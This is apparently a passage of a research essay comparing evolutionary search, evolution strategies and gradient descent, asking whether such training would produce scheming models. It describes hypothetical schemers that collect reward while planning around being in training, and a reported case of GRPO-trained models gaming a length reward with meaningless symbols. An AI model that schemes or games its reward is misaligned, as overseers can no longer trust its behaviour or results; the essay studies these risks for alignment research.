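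The structure of these maps can also help evolution. Srivastava and colleagues describe work by Greenbury and co-authors, who assigned random fitness values to the phenotypes in three realistic maps and checked whether paths without any loss of fitness led to the fittest one. Features such as large neutral sets made such paths more likely. This is compatible with the arrival of the frequent, since a path can exist and still take far too long to find. Srivastava and colleagues also mention that common RNA shapes may be reasonably fit, because small differences in structure might not affect function much. If so, a search that settles early on a common solution may lose little fitness.

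### Which phenotypes are common

In maps from genotype to phenotype, the maximum probability of a phenotype falls exponentially with its complexity. This is the same bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to the outputs of neural networks. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the intuition with a monkey at a typewriter. If the typewriter has M keys, the monkey types a given sequence of 1,000 digits with probability 1 in M to the power 1,000. If a computer runs the keystrokes as a program, the monkey can produce "01" five hundred times by typing a 21-character program, which has probability 1 in M to the power 21. Genes are more like the program than the printout, because they encode instructions for building a form, and instructions for a repetitive form can be short.

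Their clearest evidence comes from a simulation of square tiles that stick together into larger shapes. The genome specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which edges bind to which. Fitness depended only on the size of the shape and was highest at 16 tiles, so all 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size were equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn. These 17 are roughly one in a million of the possible shapes, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over in the evolutionary runs.

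The frequencies in the evolutionary runs also closely matched those in a sample of 100 million random genomes. Johnston and colleagues found the same match with other mutation rates and even with randomly assigned fitness values. This is some evidence that a population that is not uniform can still sample roughly by volume. The population of 100 produced about ten mutants per generation, well above the level at which van Nimwegen and colleagues saw robustness begin to matter. But the frequencies of different shapes in the tile simulation vary over many orders of magnitude, which may hide a moderate effect of robustness.

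They also looked for the pattern in natural molecules. Among 34,287 protein complexes in a public database, they counted how often each arrangement of subunits occurred and how many distinct binding interfaces it needed. The most frequent arrangements needed few interfaces and were highly symmetric. For RNA, they compared the shapes of natural molecules with those of random sequences. Natural molecules of 30 bases had 17,603 of about three million possible shapes. A shape's frequency in nature correlated with its frequency among random sequences at 0.71. For molecules of 100 bases, sorted into broader categories of shape, the correlation was 0.92.

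*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* uses this kind of result to suggest that if evolution on Earth started over, RNA would take on the same range of shapes again. By contrast, the five digits of vertebrate limbs may be an accident of ancestry that would not recur.

Similar biases appear in models of larger systems. Johnston and colleagues drew random values for the 156 parameters of a model of the yeast cell cycle and measured the complexity of the curve that one key protein complex traces over time. The model's curve for real yeast was the simplest they found and the most likely. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program grows from a few numerical genes and that he used to illustrate the power of selection.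 They found that random genes produce simple figures much more often than complex ones, and that in simulated populations a frequent, moderately fit figure can take over instead of a fitter but rarer one.

Simple forms may also be common in nature because they are fitter. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that when a simple physical law determines what works best, the best shape tends to be simple too. The simplicity of protein complexes and RNA could therefore come from selection, mutation or both. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026) still describes whether nature's economical designs have an adaptive advantage or are just easier for evolution to find as an open question. Fitness differences can't explain the results of the tile simulation, because all the shapes it compared were equally fit.

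Agrawal and colleagues extended the tile model to cubes in three dimensions. The probability that random rules build a given structure again fell roughly exponentially with the amount of information needed to specify its assembly. Symmetry predicted this probability less reliably. A rod of four cubes and a flat square of four cubes have the same symmetry in their classification, but the rod takes much more information to assemble because it can't reuse parts and bonds as effectively. Simplicity therefore depends on the building process. The English phrase "maximise hydrogen" is short, but its length is weak evidence about how many weight settings would give a network this goal.

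*Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) applies the same framework to the artificial evolution of computer programs. It measures the complexity of a logical function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, not counting instructions that have no effect. This measure is close to what Carlsmith calls re-writing simplicity.

It is less clear whether the bias extends to a network's goals. Johnston and colleagues caution that when very many genes affect a trait, mutation may push the trait roughly equally in all directions, and their argument may then fail. A goal that depends on small contributions from millions of weights could be a trait of this kind. Ard Louis, a physicist at Oxford, co-wrote most of these studies, as well as the two that found a simplicity bias in neural networks and a similar one in SGD.

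### Simple given what is already there

How common a solution is among all genotypes can be a poor guide to what a population will produce next. In the two-weight network, picking up anything gold and picking up any coin have the same volume. Suppose a population has weights (0.7, 0), and mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each weight. About 12% of the mutants earn a reward of at least 0.99 by taking anything gold, and 4% do so by taking only gold coins. Only about one in 500,000 does so by taking any coin. With a thousand mutants per generation, the first mutant of this last kind would take about 500 generations to appear, and by then the population would have settled on one of the other two solutions.

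Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested a version of the simplicity bound that takes the starting point into account. If x is the present phenotype and y a possible next one, the probability that a mutation turns x into y satisfies

P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

Here K(y|x) is the conditional complexity of y given x, the amount of additional information needed to produce y from x. The constants a and b play the same role as in the original bound. Given "abb", the string "abbabbabb" has low conditional complexity because it is just "abb" repeated three times. A long, irregular string also has low conditional complexity if x is the same string, since it only has to be copied. If x and y have nothing in common, K(y|x) is the same as the ordinary complexity K(y).

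A mutation can therefore be likely to produce y if y is simple or closely resembles x. Mutations must rarely produce y only if it is both complex and unlike x. The bound is again only an upper limit, so mutations may also rarely produce a phenotype that is simple or similar to x.

Dingle and colleagues tested this on five models: a daily biological clock, gene regulation, the growth of seal teeth, self-assembling tiles and simplified proteins. For each of many starting phenotypes, they checked whether phenotypes with higher conditional complexity arose from mutation less often. The relationship was statistically significant for 95% of starting phenotypes in the clock model, 92% in the tooth model and 88% in the gene regulation model, but for only 49% of the proteins and 39% of the tile shapes. Predicting how steeply the ceiling falls was even harder. They looked only at the effects of mutations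 and did not simulate populations.

The gene regulation model has no overall bias towards simple phenotypes. It produces a phenotype by multiplying the genotype by a large random matrix, and Dingle and colleagues attribute the lack of bias to the matrix containing far more information than any genotype. Even so, mutation in this model somewhat favoured phenotypes that were simple given the present one, though the correlation was weak. Mutating a network that has already learned a great deal may be similar. The effect of a small change to its weights depends on everything the network has learned, so the map from changes to behaviour is far from simple. The simplicity of random networks would then be a poor guide to what mutation produces, and the conditional bound would be more relevant.

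### Goals that are easy to reach

The conditional bound favours goals that modify the one a system already has. Suppose a network's present goal is to get gold coins in this episode. Wanting gold coins for all time might take 40 bits to specify from scratch but only 5 bits given the present goal, because it mostly involves dropping the time limit. Maximising hydrogen might take 12 bits either way. (All three numbers are invented.) If each extra bit halves the bound, the bound for hydrogen is about 270 million times as high as the bound for gold for all time when the search draws networks from scratch. When the search mutates the coin collector, the bound for gold for all time is 128 times as high as the bound for hydrogen.

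A search of this kind need not lead to the strange prediction that a model trained on coins will maximise hydrogen. If a schemer appears, its long-term goal would probably extend something that training rewarded, which is the more usual assumption.

Selection should strengthen this tendency. A model that switches to wanting hydrogen loses its reason to collect coins, unless it also knows that it is in training and plans around that fact. It would need to have this knowledge before the switch or gain it from the same mutation. A model that comes to want gold coins for all time has a reason to keep collecting them whether or not it knows it is in training, so it is more likely to survive long enough to develop the reasoning a schemer needs.

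None of this shows that schemers are the nearest alternatives. Wanting gold things in general is also an easy change from wanting gold coins, and it doesn't involve scheming. Comparing the two would require knowing the conditional complexity of each goal inside an actual network, which nobody has measured. The bias toward nearby goals also weakens when mutations are large. Dingle and colleagues note that changing a large part of the genotype at once is effectively drawing a new one at random, so the original bound applies. A long series of small, neutral changes could also move a goal far from where it started.

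### Gradient descent that stops at the first success

The arrival of the frequent may also help explain why SGD finds functions in rough proportion to their volume. In most of the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, training stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. Theories that compare SGD to a physical system settling into equilibrium may apply only after much longer training. Mingard and colleagues therefore suggest the arrival of the frequent as a better analogy, because it concerns which solutions a search reaches first. Training runs from many starting points would tend to reach a function with a large volume, much as a common phenotype is within reach of many genotypes.

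They expect the match to hold only when volumes differ enormously, and one of their experiments supports this. They gave random labels to 20% of the training images, which made the differences in volume between functions less extreme. Gradient-based training still found nearly all the high-volume functions (those it found made up 99.3% of the posterior samples), but only 24.3% of its runs ended at functions that appeared in those samples. If schemers and other high-reward models have fairly similar volumes, details of the search could likewise matter more than volume.

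Mingard and colleagues call the analogy with evolution intriguing but say that it "needs further exploration". Johnston and colleagues cite the results on SGD as support for the arrival of the frequent in evolution. Each finding makes the other more plausible, but neither set of experiments compared an evolutionary search with SGD on the same network. The two searches also reach new functions in different ways, so they could find equally common functions in a different order.

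## When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

If mutation and selection were the same process as gradient descent, any argument about schemers that held for one would hold for the other. Several derivations come close to showing that they are the same when mutations are very small. A smooth reward function is nearly linear over short distances, so a small mutation raises reward if it points even slightly uphill and lowers it if it points downhill. Selection keeps more of the uphill mutations. These are equally likely to lean to either side, so their sideways parts cancel on average, and the average surviving mutation points along the gradient, the direction in which reward rises fastest.

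### One network at a time

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, work this out for a search with a single network. Each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the loss U doesn't rise, the search keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔU, the search still keeps it with probability exp(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. For small σ, the average change in the weights per step is

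average change = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U

where ∇U is the slope of the loss in each weight. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, the search never accepts a worse network, and the average change becomes

average change = −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇U / |∇U|

Dividing the gradient by its length makes the average step equally long on steep and shallow slopes. Whitelam and colleagues call this clipped gradient descent, though "normalised" is the more common name. In both cases, individual steps vary randomly around the average.

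They tested the strict rule on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights that had to learn a sine curve. When they averaged 100 evolutionary runs from the same starting weights, the resulting weights were almost the same as those gradient descent produced. Individual runs varied around those values. When they tested the looser rule on a shallower network, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it.

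Whitelam and colleagues' inference that networks from the two methods will also generalise equally well follows for the average network, but developers use a network from a single run. For example, gradient descent always takes the two-weight network from (0.4, 0) to (0.7, 0.3), where it picks up only gold coins. Under the strict rule with σ = 0.01, evolution needs about 106 mutations to reach full reward. The average of all the runs is still (0.7, 0.3), but by then the difference between the weights has drifted by about 0.1 in a typical run, and about one run in six ends at a network that takes cupcakes.

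Smaller mutations help under the strict rule. With σ = 0.001, only about one run in 900 ends at the cupcake network. They don't help under the looser rule, because the learning rate shrinks with σ², so the search needs more steps and accumulates just as much noise.

### The best of many offspring

Genetic algorithms usually compare many mutants at once. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends the result to an algorithm in which one parent has M mutated offspring, and the best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better.

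The derivation splits each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part across it. For small mutations, only the part along the gradient affects reward, so selection picks the offspring whose mutation goes furthest uphill and leaves the part across the gradient random. The algorithm therefore follows normalised gradient descent with uneven noise, since selection changes the spread of steps along the gradient but not across it. The average uphill step is 0.40σ with one offspring and about 3.2σ with a thousand, so a thousand offspring take the search about eight times as far per generation but require a thousand times as much computation.

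The sideways part can be much larger than the uphill part. In a network with four million weights, a typical mutation moves the network about 2,000σ sideways, compared with 3.2σ uphill. Because the uphill steps add up while the sideways ones partly cancel, the total uphill movement would eventually catch up, but at these rates that would take about 380,000 generations. Such and colleagues' longest Atari run lasted 1,834 generations. Their algorithm keeps several parents, so the comparison is only rough.

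So much random movement would ruin the network if reward were sensitive to all of it. Whitelam argues that it isn't, because the loss of a neural network typically curves sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in most. He estimates how much slower evolution with one offspring is than gradient descent:

slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of all curvatures) / (largest curvature)

If all four million directions were equally curved, evolution would be about 25 million times slower. If the k-th largest curvature is proportional to 1/k^1.3, an exponent at the upper end of what researchers have measured, evolution is about 25 times slower, however many weights there are. Whitelam calls this a plausible scaling argument rather than a proof, because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and real losses may not.

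Flat directions, in which changing the weights doesn't affect reward, make evolution feasible in large networks. Mutation keeps moving the weights in these directions, even though gradient descent would have no slope to follow. Any difference between a saint and an equally rewarded schemer must lie in these same directions.

The approximation also fails near full reward, where the slope is no longer large compared with σ times the largest curvature. In the two-weight network with σ = 0.01, this happens at a reward of about 0.9998. The equivalence therefore applies to the climb to nearly full reward, but not to what happens afterwards among the networks that have reached it.

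The kind of gradient descent may matter even during the climb. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (Josz, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, normalised gradient descent tends towards flat minima if its steps shrink slowly enough. A genetic algorithm with shrinking mutations might have the same tendency, but the result is about gradient descent and doesn't establish what mutation noise would do.

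### Natural selection as a gradient method

A similar derivation applies to natural selection under six conditions:

- Fitness depends only on the genome and doesn't change over time.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are infinitesimally small.
- Only a parent and its offspring compete at any one time.
- Organisms don't mix their genomes.

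Selection can be random, as long as a fitter variant is more likely to be selected. The average surviving mutation then points along the fitness gradient. None of these conditions holds exactly in nature, but some can be relaxed. If mutations are rare enough to keep a population nearly uniform, two whole populations can be treated as parent and offspring. The last two conditions can also be dropped together. If the population mixes its genomes thoroughly and mutations are small enough for their effects to add up, each mutation's success depends only on its own effect on fitness, and the sum of the successful mutations also follows the gradient.

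Calling this process stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is more contentious, partly because the noise is different. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of training examples, and its effects on different weights can be correlated. In the two-weight network, a batch of gold coins always gives both weights the same slope, so the choice of batch can't change the difference between them. Mutation changes each weight independently, so it can change that difference. SGD's noise also disappears once a network fits every example perfectly, because the slope is then zero on every example, but mutation noise continues.

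The step size also differs. In plain gradient descent the developer sets the learning rate, but under selection the effective learning rate depends on the steepness of the slope, the size of the mutations and the strength of selection, and the developer can't set it separately.

A defender of the equivalence can answer that engineers often change the size and direction of steps. Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each weight's step using past gradients, and people still regard it as a gradient method. On this view, selection belongs to the same broad family, and the exact form of the noise is a minor detail.

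The problem with this answer is that members of the family can find networks with different properties, which is one reason there are so many of them. The family also includes almost any rule that prefers better mutants, as long as mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Only the gradient then distinguishes one direction from another, so the rule follows it on average. The equivalence is good evidence that selection increases reward, but weak evidence about inductive bias, because a preference between equally rewarded networks can come from the details that the equivalence leaves out.

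### A law that every learner obeys

An even more general account starts from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes in a population. It splits the change into two parts: fitter members leave more copies, and traits change as members copy them. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites it as

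change in average weights = M × f + b + noise

The force f is the slope of performance, the matrix M determines how far f moves the weights in each direction, and b covers momentum and other systematic changes. Frank shows that natural selection, SGD, Adam and Bayesian updating all have this form.

He also says that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". He derives it by rearranging the definition of a change in an average, so no learning process could violate it. For the same reason, it can't predict which of two equally rewarded solutions a search will find. But it does show that search methods may differ in M, which treats all weights alike in plain gradient descent. In an evolving population, M is the covariance matrix of the weights, which records how much each weight varies across the population and which weights vary together, so the population can respond to selection only in directions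 in which its members differ.

This can change the result even when the slopes are identical. Suppose a population has average weights of (0.4, 0), and the first weight has four times the variance of the second. The reward slope is the same for both weights, but the first moves four times as far. If the variances keep that ratio, the average ends up near (0.88, 0.12), a network that takes cupcakes, whereas gradient descent from the same point finds one that picks up only gold coins. So the past mutation and selection that produced the population's current variation can act as an inductive bias.

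### Changes too large for a slope

Evolutionary searches don't have to use small mutations. As Whitelam and colleagues increased the mutation size, the average of the evolutionary runs stopped matching gradient descent, although the search could still learn. When the mutations were large enough, it stopped learning altogether. Some mutations, such as adding a neuron or a connection, are discrete changes with no small version, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

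Evolution in a varied population can differ from gradient descent for other reasons. If members compete against one another, each one's reward depends on the other members, so the reward landscape changes as the population evolves. Recombination resembles gradient descent only while the effects of mutations are additive. If two large changes work well separately but badly together, mixing them produces poor offspring, and selection starts to favour changes that combine well with the rest of the population.

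Gradient descent and mutation with selection can treat the same function differently when a network has a redundant part. Suppose a network contains two identical modules and a final step that uses their outputs if they agree and otherwise produces nonsense. Improving the network then requires changing both modules in the same way.

Random mutation rarely keeps the two modules matched. Suppose each module has ten weights, and the network works only if each weight stays close to its counterpart in the other module, within a tenth of the typical difference that mutation creates between them. A mutation that changes all the weights has about an 8% chance of meeting this condition for one pair, and about a 1 in 100 billion chance for all ten. Almost every mutation that affects the modules therefore ruins the network and is removed by selection, so the modules stay as they are.

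Gradient descent has no such difficulty, as long as the final step responds smoothly to disagreement. When the modules agree, a tiny disagreement barely reduces performance, so the gradient points towards improving both at once, and gradient descent changes all 20 weights together. It can still be slow if the modules do the same job with different weights, because the settings at which they agree may then form a curved ridge, and gradient descent has to take very small steps to stay on it.

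The example doesn't contradict the derivations, because evolution would follow the gradient here too if the penalty were smooth and the mutations were small enough. But the mutations might have to be so small that the search makes hardly any progress, and a result that holds in the limit of tiny mutations may not hold at the sizes developers use.

### Reward averaged over a cloud

ES resembles gradient descent more closely than a genetic algorithm does, but it climbs a different quantity. It judges a weight setting θ by the average reward of randomly perturbed copies:

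J_σ(θ) = average of J(θ + σε)

Here J is the reward, and ε is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. The ES update follows the slope of J_σ, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out that it can do this even when J has no useful slope. Suppose the two-weight network gets a reward of 1 for picking up a gold coin and 0 for leaving it. At (0.4, 0), small changes in the weights don't change the reward, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights where they are. With σ = 0.2, about 11% of the perturbed copies pick up the coin, and ES moves the weights towards those copies.

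When the reward is smooth and σ is small, the difference between the two quantities depends on curvature. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) gives the expansion

J_σ(θ) ≈ J(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures of J at θ)

The curvatures at a peak are negative, and more negative the sharper the peak, so the averaging in ES lowers the reward more at sharp peaks than at flat ones. In the original two-weight problem, the curvature is the same everywhere, so averaging lowers the reward equally at every point and doesn't change how the solutions rank.

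In one dimension, suppose the reward has a narrow peak with height 1 and width 0.1, and far away a broad peak with height 0.8 and width 1. Both have the shape of a bell curve, and "width" means its standard deviation. Averaging over perturbations of size σ changes a peak's height to

new height = height × width / √(width² + σ²)

| σ | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
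| 0.076 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Above about 0.076, the broad peak is better on ES's objective, even though its best network gets less reward. ES still climbs locally, so it may stay on the narrow peak if it starts there and its perturbations don't reach the broad one. If the narrow peak is a spike on the side of the broad one, enough averaging removes it as a separate peak, and ES climbs to the broad summit.

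With more weights, smaller perturbations are enough, because the reduction applies once per dimension. If both peaks have the same widths in all 100 dimensions, then at σ = 0.01 the narrow peak falls to 0.61 while the broad one stays at 0.80. So a small σ doesn't necessarily make the averaging harmless. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds the gap between averaged and plain reward by Mσ, where M is the steepest slope of the reward, and calls it negligible at σ = 0.001. But perturbing d weights moves the network a distance of about σ√d, so in general the bound has to be Mσ√d, which at that σ is about 32 times M for a billion weights. The actual gap may be far smaller, but we can't conclude that from the bound. The paper also notes that normalising the rewards in each batch, as Hayes and colleagues do, breaks the exact link between the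 update and the slope of J_σ.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the preference for broad regions on two-dimensional landscapes. In one, a ring of high reward surrounded a hole with no reward. With large perturbations, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the perturbed copies landed on the ring. With very small ones, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as gradient descent did. Developers normally keep the network at the centre of the perturbed copies, so they could end up with one that scores badly although its neighbours score well. On another landscape, large perturbations let ES cross a gap with zero reward, but only when there was higher reward on the other side.

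The preference also appeared in a network with about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated humanoid. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks with each of three methods to about the same reward, then perturbed their weights. Networks trained with ES kept significantly more of their reward than those trained with TRPO, a gradient-based method. Networks trained with a genetic algorithm kept the least, even when the perturbations were as small as the mutations used in their training.

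This last finding suggests that the theory of mutational robustness may not apply to every evolutionary search. The genetic algorithm had a population of 12,501 and ran for 1,000 generations, yet its networks were more fragile than those from gradient-based training. Its mutations were about nine times smaller than the perturbations in ES, because larger ones had destabilised the search. Such small mutations may have created little pressure towards robustness.

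Lehman and colleagues also suggest that robust networks may be more compressible, because their weights need less numerical precision. If so, ES would have its own bias towards networks that take fewer bits to specify. They did not test this, and such networks would not necessarily have simpler goals.

### Closer to volume sampling or further from it

In the limit where evolution is exactly gradient descent, its outcome also depends on the starting point, so the probability of finding a given type of model doesn't match the volume of parameter space that type occupies. Real evolutionary searches depart from this limit in ways that have opposing effects on the mismatch.

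Tolerating small losses of reward brings evolution closer to volume sampling. Whitelam and colleagues show that, under the looser acceptance rule, the long-run probability of weights x is proportional to exp(−βU(x)). If something keeps the weights within bounds, this is the strong version of the volume hypothesis with a uniform prior. The same search can therefore look like gradient descent at first and like a volume sampler later. In the two-weight network with σ = 0.01, reaching full reward takes on the order of a hundred mutations, but spreading along the whole line of solutions takes at least several thousand. Developers who stop at the first good network would mostly see behaviour that looks like gradient descent.

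A search that never accepts a lower reward may not reach the second stage. Each mutation it accepts brings the reward closer to its exact maximum, so the next mutation is less likely to be accepted. In the two-weight case, the search would accept only a dozen or so of the next million mutations after reaching the line, and would stay close to where it arrived. Noisy scores let it move more freely, because a slightly worse network sometimes gets a lucky evaluation. Very large mutations also favour volume sampling, because they amount to random guesses, but in a large network these almost never succeed.

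Keeping a large, varied population usually has the opposite effect, because robustness, recombination and the population's existing variation can favour some equally rewarded networks out of proportion to their volume.

When ES uses a σ much larger than the width of either peak in the one-dimensional example, the averaged heights are proportional to height times width, which is roughly the amount of reward under each peak. ES then compares regions by something like volume, but it doesn't sample them in proportion to volume. If two equally rewarded regions of different sizes are both within reach of its perturbations, ES tends to move towards the larger one every time. Regions that its perturbations never reach have no effect on it. A thousand small, scattered regions of schemers would all add to the schemers' share under volume sampling, but only the nearby ones would affect ES.

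## Evolutionary fine-tuning of pretrained language models

Developers now use evolution on large language models mainly after gradient descent has done most of the work. Gradient descent first trains the model to predict text (pretraining), and evolution then improves it on particular tasks (fine-tuning). The search therefore begins at one weight setting, θ₀, and the volume that matters is no longer the volume of all weight space. A counting argument has to compare schemers with other high-reward models in the neighbourhood of θ₀. If the search tries random perturbations ε in which each weight changes by a typical amount σ, the odds that a high-reward model it finds is a schemer are

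P(θ₀ + ε is a high-reward schemer) / P(θ₀ + ε is another kind of high-reward model)

The neighbourhood can make a large difference even when the architecture and reward are the same. In the two-weight network, 53% of the high-reward settings under the uniform prior from 0 to 1 picked up only gold coins, compared with about 25% of the high-reward mutants of (0.7, 0).

Schemers could therefore fill most of the high-reward volume under the original prior and be almost absent near θ₀, or the reverse, depending on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that already represents its own training and the distant future may need only a small change to start scheming, while there may be no schemers near a model that lacks these concepts. Gradient descent also produced θ₀, so any bias it has for or against schemers takes effect before evolution begins.

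The count also depends on σ. In a space with billions of dimensions, d, nearly all random perturbations of a given σ land at almost the same distance from θ₀, about σ√d. The "neighbourhood" is therefore a thin shell, and shells at different distances may contain different proportions of schemers.

### A population of thirty

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used ES to adjust all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A population of 30 was enough, although researchers had generally assumed that ES needs populations in the thousands, even for much smaller networks. Each perturbed model gave its most likely answer to every question, so differences in reward came only from differences in weights.

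The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Averaged over the seven models, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best setting of GRPO, a widely used gradient-based method. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, compares their rewards, and makes the words of the better answers more likely.

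Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code with a different implementation of GRPO and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by a few points. Two of the models they tested on Countdown also appear in the earlier study:

| Model | Study | ES accuracy | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
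| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, ES did about equally well in both studies, while GRPO's accuracy more than doubled from one to the other. The results seem to differ mostly because one group got GRPO to work better. ES can clearly fine-tune models of this size, but it is less certain that it outperforms GRPO.

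### Short answers and nonsense symbols

Qiu and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one, but not for correctness. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned this reward by outputting a few meaningless symbols, until the researchers added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. They saw no hacking in the ES runs, which reached similar rewards without such a penalty.

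They suggest two reasons. First, ES increases the average reward of many perturbed models, so a hack that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to that average. Second, GRPO adds randomness at every word, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that raises the reward. They present this as a hypothesis, and the test covers one model and one simple hack. A hack that still worked after small changes to the weights would score well under ES too.

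Even a robust finding here would be little evidence about scheming. A schemer can earn its reward exactly as the developers intended, so there is no obvious reason why a method that avoids meaningless symbols would also avoid schemers. The argument about the cloud counts against schemers only if small random changes to their weights often make them misjudge when to behave.

### A population of a million

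Pretraining with ES requires far more candidates than fine-tuning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* trains a small language model from random weights with populations of up to 1,048,576, and reports that large populations are necessary for this. It makes such large populations practical by building each perturbation from two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 17 million. The update averages many such perturbations, so it can still change the matrix in many directions.

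The resulting model encoded test text at 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent. This shows that evolution can train a language model without a gradient-trained starting point, in which case the volume of the whole weight space becomes relevant again. The comparison isn't evidence that ES is the better method for pretraining, because the ES model was a recurrent network that used only integers, while the other was a transformer with ordinary 32-bit weights.

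The same paper proves that ES approaches plain gradient descent as models grow, if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. Qiu and colleagues didn't meet this condition, because they used the same σ for all their Countdown models, although the largest had 16 times as many weights as the smallest. The theorem also describes a limit, so it can't settle what happens in any particular model. It therefore gives no assurance that ES and gradient descent would find the same kind of solution here.

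### Guessing near the pretrained weights

The small populations that suffice for fine-tuning suggest that good solutions are common near pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how common. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises a model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P(s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m)

They added noise with σ = 0.005 to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, making 500 perturbed copies of each. At 0.5 billion parameters, none of the copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 8% did so on Countdown. At 32 billion parameters, 64% did so on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share also rose with model size when the researchers counted only copies that improved by several points.

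The density is high enough for guess and check to work as a fine-tuning method, although it is hopeless from random weights in a large network. Gan and Isola tried 5,000 random perturbations of the pretrained weights, kept the 50 best models, and chose each answer by majority vote. With equal training compute, this mostly matched or beat PPO (another gradient-based method), GRPO and ES on models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, it benefited from using 50 models at test time, and the best single model did much worse. Accuracy stayed near zero when the method was applied to models without pretraining.

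Some of the improvement is superficial. On GSM8K, the vote brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 86.7% accuracy. Of the gain, 12.3 percentage points came from correct reasoning on problems that the original model got wrong, and 19.0 came from putting answers that were already right into the required format. A high density of improved models therefore does not imply a high density of models with new abilities.

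For a counting argument, how high-scoring models differ matters more than how many there are. Gan and Isola tested each perturbed model on seven tasks, including code, chemistry and story writing, and found that models that improved on one task often got worse at others. This specialisation increased with model size. High-reward models near the same pretrained weights can therefore behave quite differently outside the task they were selected on. A saint and a schemer would also behave differently outside that task, but a difference in chemistry scores is not evidence that two models have different goals.

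A model's pretraining data seems to determine which behaviours lie nearby in weight space. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves and then perturbed their weights. When a network had been trained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, the perturbed copies continued a given curve in many different ways. When it had been trained only on straight lines, nearly all the copies drew straight lines. Perturbing an untrained network hardly changed its output. If language models are similar, schemers are more likely to be nearby when pretraining has taught the model to produce some kind of strategic, deceptive behaviour.

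### Eighteen models and nine behaviours

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the search on 18 models from seven families. For each model and noise size, they drew 300 perturbations, picked the 20 best on one set of questions and tested those again on another. They counted a perturbed model as an expert if it still wrote fluently and scored at least 10 percentage points above the original on the second set. On GSM8K, an average of 20% of the retested models were experts.

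That figure can't be compared directly with the 64% from the earlier study. It is a share of the 20 best perturbations, so it means about four experts in 300, or a little over 1%, plus any that the first test missed. The criterion is also much stricter, and a model that already does well has less room to improve by 10 points.

The share varied widely around the average. It was 87% for two of the 18 models and 68% for a third, but at most 3% for ten. Size alone doesn't guarantee a dense supply of experts, since the largest Qwen model in the test, with 27 billion parameters, reached only 12%.

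Gröger and colleagues also searched for nine behaviours, such as answering in French, using bullet points, or writing like a pirate or a grumpy critic. Only 1.3% of the models retested for these behaviours were experts, and the search found experts in 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It found none for French, the pirate or the critic.

To explain this, they trained a small adjustment to each model that produced the behaviour, then measured how far they could scale or rotate the adjustment before it lost half its effect. Some behaviours tolerated much larger changes than others. Random search found no experts for the least tolerant quarter of the combinations, but found some for 17% of the most tolerant quarter. Training can therefore produce a behaviour that occupies too little of the neighbourhood for random guesses to find.

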